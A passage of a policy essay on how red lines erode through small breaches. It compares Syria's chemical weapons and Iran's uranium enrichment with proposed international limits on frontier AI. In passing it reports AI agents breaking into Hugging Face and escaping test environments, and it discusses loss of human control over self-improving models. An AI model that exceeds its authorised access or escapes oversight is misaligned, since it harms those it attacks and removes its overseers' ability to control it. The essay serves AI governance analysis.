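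Defenders of the decision reply that the threat achieved more than bombing would have. Syria joined the treaty "to avoid the threat of airstrikes", according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Bombs could not have safely destroyed 1,300 tons of chemicals, and hitting a depot might have released the gas. Shipping the stockpile abroad also kept it out of reach of the Islamic State, which captured large parts of Syria in 2014. Israel, which had long prepared for a Syrian chemical attack, stopped distributing gas masks to its citizens that year.

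After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search for the chemical weapons he had kept. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, separately stored chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. According to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the rockets included the type used at Ghouta. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) adds that some of the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, the Syrian human rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany argues that the discovery proves the 2013 declaration was "a deliberate fraud".

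It is still unclear how much Assad held back. Syria has since declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, but that these belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions. In its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW listed 19 unresolved questions about the original declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical agents. It had visited just over 20 locations by May, but more than 100 undeclared ones may have had some part in the programme. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared.

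The deal's defenders are probably right that it removed most of the stockpile, since nothing found so far approaches 1,300 tons. But Assad kept enough to carry out further sarin attacks, and the deal did little to restrict chlorine. The threat worked when it was large and imminent and Assad could avert it by handing over weapons. It was much less effective at enforcing a standing ban on use, which would have required someone to respond to each new attack.

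### Approaching a line from below

A missile strike risked killing civilians and drawing the United States further into the war, and after September 2015 it also risked hitting the Russian forces that had come to support Assad. No president was likely to accept those risks over one chlorine cylinder that injured a dozen people. Assad's government could therefore use salami tactics, making many small attacks that together achieved a great deal.

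The line eroded as a result. In 2012 it covered the use, and even the movement, of chemical weapons. About 300 attacks took place between Ghouta and 2018, and they led to two rounds of strikes, one after a major sarin attack and the other after dozens of people died on camera. Chlorine is less deadly than sarin, which could justify a milder response. But no government announced a separate rule for chlorine, and Obama made its status less clear in 2015 by saying that it had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon.

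Milder responses were slow. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, including any chlorine meant for attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, three years after Douma, the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights. Schneider and Lütkefend proposed attacking the means of delivery instead. Syria nominally had 51 transport helicopters of the relevant type, but only 10 to 15 still worked in July 2018, so destroying a few would have directly reduced the government's ability to drop chlorine. It would also have reduced its ability to drop ordinary barrel bombs, making the United States more clearly a party to the war.

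AI rules can leave a similar gap. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A rule could require a short suspension of the work involved after any escape from a test environment, however little damage it did. A short suspension would disrupt a company much less than a full halt, so the company would have less reason to argue that each escape was too minor to count.

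## Iran's uranium enrichment: limits approached and passed in stages

Iran announced in advance most of the steps by which it passed the limits in its 2015 nuclear agreement, whereas Syria's government hid and denied its chemical attacks. Inspectors also regularly measured the results of Iran's steps, so the other parties knew roughly how far it had gone. They still took more than six years to impose the agreement's main penalty.

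### Why 20 percent is most of the way to 90 percent

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most nuclear power stations need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent.

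About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all 7, enrichment would reach 20 percent after it removed 965 of the other atoms. Removing another 23 would raise enrichment to about 60 percent, and removing 4 more would raise it to about 90.

Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but the pattern is similar. Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, says about 70 percent of the work is already done for low-enriched uranium and 90 percent for uranium enriched to 20 percent. The standard formula for separation work gives about 98 percent for uranium enriched to 60 percent.

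Suppose a plant working at a steady rate needs 100 days to turn a batch of natural uranium into weapons-grade material. The batch would reach 3.67 percent enrichment, the limit Iran later accepted, on about day 64. It would reach 20 percent on day 90 and 60 percent on day 98. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the work each step takes. Going from 3.67 to 4.5 percent would take about five days, and going from 20 to 60 percent only seven or eight.

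### The line Netanyahu drew in 2012

On 27 September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. Iran was then enriching uranium to 20 percent, which it said was for research reactors. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’* reports that Netanyahu wanted the line "before Iran completes the second stage". Iran would complete that stage when it had enough 20 percent uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment, which he expected by the following summer at the latest.

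Estimates of the quantity varied. Allison put it at 250 kilograms of gas, and BICOM, a pro-Israel British research group, put it at about 225. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) cited unconfirmed reports of 240 kilograms but thought 200 might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites, tracked both how much enriched uranium Iran made and how much it kept as gas. The August figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012) and its 2013 successor. The figures for the months between come from summaries of IAEA reports in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* and in Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*. The last pair of figures comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

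| Date | Total made at 20% (kg) | Kept as gas (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 232 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

After the speech, Iran went on making about 15 kilograms a month. If it had kept all of this as gas, its stock would have reached 250 kilograms around July 2013, about when Netanyahu predicted. Instead it turned much of the gas into uranium oxide, a powder that is used in reactor fuel and can't go straight back into centrifuges. The stock grew by 44 kilograms in the three months after August 2012, but by only 4 between May and August 2013.

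The speech may not have been the reason Iran's stock stayed below the line. Iran had begun converting gas to powder in December 2011, nine months before the speech, and it did make reactor fuel from the powder. But the stock rose quickly towards the line and then nearly stopped growing, which suggests that Iran took the threat seriously. Iran also gave up little by complying, because it could keep enriching and call the conversion a fuel programme.

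The line left other routes open. Davenport and colleagues thought Iran might turn the powder back into gas within a week or two, though it could lose as much as 60 percent of the material and would struggle to hide the work from inspectors. Iran also kept installing centrifuges. Between August 2012 and August 2013, the number of complete cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in the main hall at Natanz, its largest enrichment plant, rose from 55 to 95, but Iran was running only 54 on each date. With the rest switched on, it could have finished enriching a given stock faster, so the same 250 kilograms would have been more dangerous in 2013 than in 2012, even though the line had not changed.

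Under an interim agreement reached in November 2013, Iran had diluted or converted its entire 209-kilogram stock of 20% enriched uranium by July 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*. Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake", though Allison pointed out that it satisfied Netanyahu's own red line.

### A year of warning, built from several limits

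In July 2015 Iran reached a full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The other parties would lift sanctions, and Iran would accept limits listed in EEAS's *Annex I*, which the EU's diplomatic service published:

- enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, for 15 years
- a stock of no more than 300 kilograms of gas at that level, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years
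- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, all of the oldest type, for 10 years
- no enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years

None of the first three numbers is an obvious stopping place. The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (its "breakout time"). Analysts could therefore convert any breach into lost warning time and add up the losses from several small breaches. AI companies' policies have no comparable measure, so it is much harder to tell how much protection a series of small revisions has removed.

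The agreement also had a severe penalty called snapback. If a party complained to the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The power to trigger snapback would expire in October 2025. Iran stated in the agreement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop honoring its own commitments, which works much like a rival clause.

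### Iran's steps from 2019 to 2021

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the agreement's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. That August, the IAEA (2018) found Iran within its limits on enrichment level, uranium stockpile and centrifuges, so the withdrawal was not a response to Iran breaching those limits.

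Iran kept to the agreement for another year. A timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) records that on 3 May 2019 the United States threatened to punish anyone who helped Iran sell or exchange surplus uranium. Such sales and exchanges had been Iran's main way of staying under the 300-kilogram limit. Iran then said it would abandon its commitments in stages unless Europe made up for the lost trade.

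| Date | What Iran did | Enriched uranium (limit: 203 kg) | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stock limit, then enriched to 4.5% | Just over the limit | About 12 months |
| September to November 2019 | Installed faster centrifuges and resumed enrichment at Fordow | 372 kg | Under 12 months |
| January 2020 | Renounced all limits on centrifuge numbers | 2,105 kg by September | 3 to 4 months by September |
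| November 2020 | Began using faster centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz | 2,443 kg | About 3 months |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% at Fordow | More than 2,443 kg | About 3 months |
| February 2021 | Made uranium metal and ended short-notice inspections | Still rising | About 3 months |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% | Still rising | 3 months or less |

Iran's early increases in its enriched uranium stockpile and centrifuges looked technical, but they cut its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, by about nine months. Most of the warning time was gone before Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent.

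By contrast, Iran made only 3.6 grams of uranium metal, while a weapon's core would need about 500. Yet Britain, France and Germany warned of "potentially grave military implications" and said Iran had no credible civilian use for the metal, according to USIP's *Biden & Iran*. The agreement banned making any uranium metal, so even a few grams clearly broke it.

### Slices or bargaining chips

On one account, Iran was using salami tactics, starting with breaches too small to provoke a crisis and making each one the starting point for the next. *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that opposed the 2015 agreement, sets out a timeline of Iran's steps alongside American policy. It places the most serious steps after the election of Joe Biden, who had promised to return to the agreement.

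On the other account, Iran was responding to an American breach with steps it could undo. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called them "remedial" and said they were reversible if the other side met its obligations. Iran told inspectors what it was doing. In September 2020, Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association noted that production had not sped up that year and took this as a sign that Iran was not racing for a bomb. The Arms Control Association (2021) estimated that Iran could reverse most of its breaches within three months.

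The second account better fits the steps up to January 2020. Iran took them under the heaviest American pressure, so declining pressure can't explain them.

The timing of the later steps fits both accounts. Biden won the election in November 2020, and later that month assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering much larger steps (Davenport, *Iran's Nuclear Progress*), despite opposition from President Hassan Rouhani's government. Iran announced enrichment to 60 percent on 13 April 2021, a week after talks on restoring the agreement began in Vienna and two days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

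The claim that everything was reversible also weakened. Iran could dilute uranium or switch off a centrifuge, but its engineers would still know how to run faster machines and make uranium metal. Because of that knowledge, a step meant as leverage could leave the country permanently closer to a bomb.

Either way, the limits eroded. Neither the American withdrawal nor Iran's response rested on evidence that enrichment had become less dangerous.

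### Why the penalty came late

At first the Europeans mostly urged Iran to return to the agreement. They set up a channel for trade outside the American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. In January 2020, after Iran renounced its centrifuge limits, Britain, France and Germany started the agreement's dispute process and then extended the deadlines. That August the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions through snapback, but most of the Security Council replied that it had lost that right by leaving the agreement. In November the Europeans said Iran was "hollowing out" the agreement's main benefits, but they still did not use snapback themselves.

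In the slicing model, expecting more slices is a reason to enforce early, and the Europeans could expect more because Iran kept announcing its next step. But they had reason to doubt that enforcement would work. In January 2020, Zarif had threatened that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if they took the matter to the Security Council. Iran's withdrawal could have ended inspections altogether, so enforcement might have brought a bomb closer.

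The Europeans' best response also depended on Iran's motive. If Iran wanted sanctions relief, offering some might have reversed its steps with less loss than a confrontation. If it wanted to advance its program in small steps, relief would have helped fund the next one. The model leaves out buying off the challenger, which the Europeans were trying to do.

Snapback was also too severe a response to small breaches. The Europeans could use it only once, and doing so would probably have destroyed what remained of an agreement that the United States had broken first. Waiting kept the threat available, and the talks in Vienna gave them a reason to wait.

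The talks stalled in 2022. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that breakout time had fallen to about 12 days. This drop from three months was much smaller than the earlier one from a year to three months, but it left very little time for any response except force.

Netanyahu's old red line had been easier to defend because Israel could decide by itself when to act and Iran could comply without stopping enrichment. But Iran crossed that line too in 2022, when its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent exceeded the limit. Netanyahu was out of office at the time, and Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until three years later.

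The deadline for using snapback finally forced Britain, France and Germany to decide, and they began the process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Israel and the United States had already gone to war with Iran.

### Bombed plants and missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duties to inspectors. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

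The attacks did far more physical damage to the programme than years of warnings had, but they also caused the IAEA to lose most of its knowledge of the programme. The agency estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency could not establish how much remained, in what form or where.

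Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the deadline, though Iran's foreign minister said in early December that diplomacy was still possible.

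Iran had not let inspectors return to the plants bombed in 2025. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its security chief also ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The IAEA did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Uranium at 60 percent needs so little further enrichment that even a small hidden plant could bring it to weapons grade, so any new limit on enrichment would depend on finding the existing stock first.

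## Proposed treaties and shared industry limits

Inspectors could check limits on Iran's uranium by weighing it, but anyone who wants an international limit on advanced AI must first choose what to measure. Some proposals would limit what a model may do, while others would limit the computing power used for it, how soon a company may deploy it, or how well it predicts text. Scientists, campaigners and company executives have made these proposals, but governments have not adopted any of them as a treaty.

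### Lines around behaviour

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a statement in Beijing with five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its developers about any of these abilities. The scientists wanted governments to register the largest models, and they wanted developers to prove that their models would not cross the lines.

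These lines are easy to remember, but the words "unduly" and "substantially" leave as much room for argument as the wording of company policies. No institution is responsible for applying the lines either, so nobody had the job of deciding whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did serious enough harm to cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it. The call gave examples but left the choice of limits to governments, so people could support it while disagreeing about what the limits should be. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

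In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not specify when it should.

### A cap on training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty with numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, with three thresholds:

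- a ban on training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP
- a ban on giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training
- monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP

Sixteen H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for regulating a developer and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

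By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so MIRI's draft treaty doesn't try to stop people from using them. It limits further training to stop people from making them much more capable.

Two earlier proposals, *Taking control* (2023) and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also put the ban at 10^24. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes a different plan that would reserve development above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and set a further limit at 2.5 × 10^25. Another plan would use a "tolerable" level of risk instead of a number.

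Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would follow trends in AI and could adjust the thresholds. The 2023 treaty would have countries report suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. A numerical limit makes a breach easy to define, but members would still need to agree on how differently to treat a training run 10 percent over the limit and one ten times over it.

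### Why a fixed cap loosens by itself

As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap on operations allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to one twenty-seventh of its original level.

The threefold figure is close to the main published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

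Progress may be faster now that AI helps with the research. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This finding covers overall progress at one company, so it is not a direct estimate of training efficiency. If training efficiency were also improving twice as fast, the halving time would be about four months.

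| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain in one year | Gain in three years | Cap equivalent to 10^24 today, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 6× | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 23× | 4.4 × 10^22 |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 147× | 6.8 × 10^21 |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× | 2.0 × 10^21 |

In the two fastest cases, the cap would have to fall below the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s could perform 2 × 10^21 operations in about a day and a half, so inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips.

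The proposed limits have already loosened in this way. MIRI's draft came two years after the treaty proposed in 2023 and set its ban at the same figure, 10^24 operations. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, that figure allowed about eight times as much effective compute by then.

MIRI's draft deals with this partly by letting the technical body change the thresholds. It also restricts research into more efficient training methods. If that restriction cut the rate of progress to a quarter, the compute needed would halve every 32 months, and over three years a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of about 2 instead of 23. The restriction could therefore matter more than the exact cap. But it would be harder to enforce, because researchers can develop and test many ideas with far less hardware than it takes to train a leading model.

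### A wait before a model improves its successors

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait before using a new frontier model to build better ones. The wait would apply to each model with "significantly greater capabilities" and would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Amodei wanted a principled limit because using AI to improve AI ranges from routine help with code to models that build their successors without human involvement.

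This rule has a practical advantage over most red lines because a breach can be measured in days. A company that starts using a model on day 50 of a 60-day wait is 10 days early, and the agency could add 10 or 20 days to the company's next wait.

The weak point is the phrase "significantly greater", because a company could improve its model in many small steps and argue that no single step qualified. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, generously assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. Even then, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

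Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the same group's model to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day trial version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, their similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

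These waits would be shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic should not make a longer wait depend on its competitors accepting one. He argues that a company that thinks it may be on course for catastrophe should take any delay it can get.

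### OpenAI's thresholds without numbers

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

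OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

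The proposal is incomplete in the places where red lines usually erode. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the test of whether people can monitor a model. The limits would also rise as confidence in safety improved and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a common measure would be useful, but developers can't violate a limit until its value is set.

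*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea despite several problems. A company could manipulate the score. In the paper's simplest example, a highly capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler changes to the training data or method. A model can also gain abilities after its initial training without crossing a perplexity limit. Pachocki also had not named anyone to judge compliance.

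They also worry about an "overhang", a stock of better methods that companies develop but can't yet use in a full training run. If companies later relaxed the limit, they could apply several years of improvements at once, so a small change in the wording might produce a large jump in capability. The authors still think the extra time could be worth having, especially if companies lifted the limit gradually.

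### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, after a summit with China, the American government announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel.

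The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

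Neither government has named a level of capability or compute at which development should stop. The incident channel could still help with small breaches, because it lets each government ask about an event before accusing the other.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

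The researchers were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Transparency is easier to support when people disagree about where a limit belongs, though it isn't a substitute for one. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would progress, with those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth.

The sample can't show what the whole field thinks. The interviewers invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts. There has also been a year of rapid progress since the interviews.

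Making a red line for automated research more concrete can move it further from the danger it is meant to prevent, which is that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. "No loss of control" describes that danger well, but nobody can test for it in advance. A limit on compute or perplexity is much easier to check, but a company can stay within it and still create the danger, or break it with a harmless model. Anthropic's successive definitions of its research threshold show how much room this trade-off leaves for revision.

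Seventeen of the participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. A red line that applied only to public release would not cover those systems.

### The case against red lines

One objection is that red lines are premature. Researchers are still learning how to measure AI's risks, so a treaty could lock in the wrong limit and delay useful products. If only some countries complied, the treaty might also help a hostile one get ahead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for that reason.

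Supporters of early limits reply that waiting has risks too. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that the Hugging Face attack and poor security at AI companies are already enough evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. Governments could start with a temporary limit and correct it later. But they would need a rule for changing the limit, or companies will treat every disagreement about the evidence as a reason to loosen it.

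A second objection is that nobody can define the lines well enough. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that no one knows what proposals to "pace" AI mean in practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains why it is difficult to borrow methods from other industries. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in settings that nobody can fully describe in advance.

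But a red line can be useful without a perfect definition. The nuclear test ban doesn't define "explosion", yet the major powers no longer test openly. Negotiators can also choose a rule that is easier to check than the risk itself, such as a waiting period, provided they keep asking whether it still reduces that risk.

The third objection is that AI has already crossed the proposed lines. For years, companies have used models to improve other models, and leading models can now carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Governments that adopt a limit AI has already crossed may have to choose between ignoring it and demanding an immediate halt.

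Governments have often banned things that already existed. For example, they agreed to the comprehensive test ban after about 2,000 nuclear tests. MIRI's draft would leave existing AI models in use but restrict further training. The effect of a red line on self-improvement depends greatly on its wording. The Beijing line forbids self-improvement only without human approval, so researchers' ordinary use of AI wouldn't break it. But staff could comply by approving requests automatically, which wouldn't provide much control.

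Westover has a different objection to lines that apply only once a model becomes dangerous. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He argues that companies might not stop in time, and that someone could steal a nearly dangerous model before they do. He also doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing argument that a very capable model is safe, so reviewers under commercial pressure might approve weak arguments.

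Westover would rather slow research immediately, for example by banning the use of any model less than six months old in AI research. This red line would apply to how companies do research instead of what a model can do, so it could take effect without an argument about whether danger had arrived. But it could erode, because companies would have an incentive to classify AI research as something else.

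### Remedies for erosion

**Early-warning limits.** A limit set below the banned level can trigger action while there is still time to respond. In MIRI's draft, monitoring begins at a hundredth of the compute that would break the ban. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, a run at the monitoring threshold could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about four and a half years, or in just over two years if it doubled every four months. The gap therefore gives only limited warning, and negotiators should recheck it as methods improve.

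Crossing a warning limit can also become routine. Google's model passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it doubted that figure. If nothing happens after a warning, staff may learn to ignore the next one. Each warning should have a modest consequence of its own, such as an outside test before training continues.

**Outside adjudication.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. An outside judge would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed whoever makes them, but would still rather trust the government than the companies to weigh the public's interests.

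Governments also have their own interests, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon blacklisted it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases, but through a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Separating the investigators who establish the facts from the people who impose penalties would help, because the investigators could then publish an unwelcome finding even if politicians chose not to act on it.

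Any judge would also need to know how companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research, including a waiting period, depends on this information, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He proposes regular reports with independent audits.

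In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using such reports to enforce a cap on the share of compute spent on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the estimated effect of Amodei's wait, though companies would have to give up much more. The baseline would matter here too, because a cap set as a share of a company's current compute would let it double this research by doubling its chips. Westover suggests measuring against spending at the end of 2026, which would prevent this.

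**Automatic, graded responses** could make it worthwhile to enforce limits against small violations. In the slicing model, a defender who loses 10 by enforcing won't do so to save a slice worth 5. If a milder response would protect the slice at a loss of only 3, enforcing makes sense every time. Even after six such responses, the defender would have lost 18, compared with 30 for giving everything up. Under such a rule, a company that exceeded its research allowance by 2 percentage points in one quarter might lose 4 points in the next.

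If penalties were automatic, officials would not have to decide whether each small breach deserved a confrontation. But the penalty has to exceed what the company gains from the breach, or breaking the rule would still be worthwhile. Automatic penalties also give staff a reason to hide or reinterpret bad results. A lighter penalty for companies that report their own breaches would reduce that temptation, provided auditors had a good chance of finding unreported ones. Some breaches, such as losing control of a highly capable model, would be too dangerous for a graded response.

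**Amendment rules that favour tightening.** Amodei's proposed agency could lengthen the waiting period without new legislation, and he mentions no matching power to shorten it. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A treaty could likewise let its technical body tighten a limit alone but require published evidence, a delay and a large majority of members to loosen one.

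This would not be enough for a compute cap, which loosens whenever members do nothing. The treaty could instead lower the cap every eight months unless members voted to keep it unchanged. The 1936 naval treaty had the opposite default, and its gun limit rose automatically because one country refused to accept it.

Such a rule would make some corrections slower. If training efficiency stopped improving, a falling cap would restrict more and more harmless work, so members would need a realistic way to stop lowering it. Countries might also demand a very loose initial limit if they knew it would be hard to relax later. A country that disliked the result could still withdraw, as Japan did from the naval treaties.
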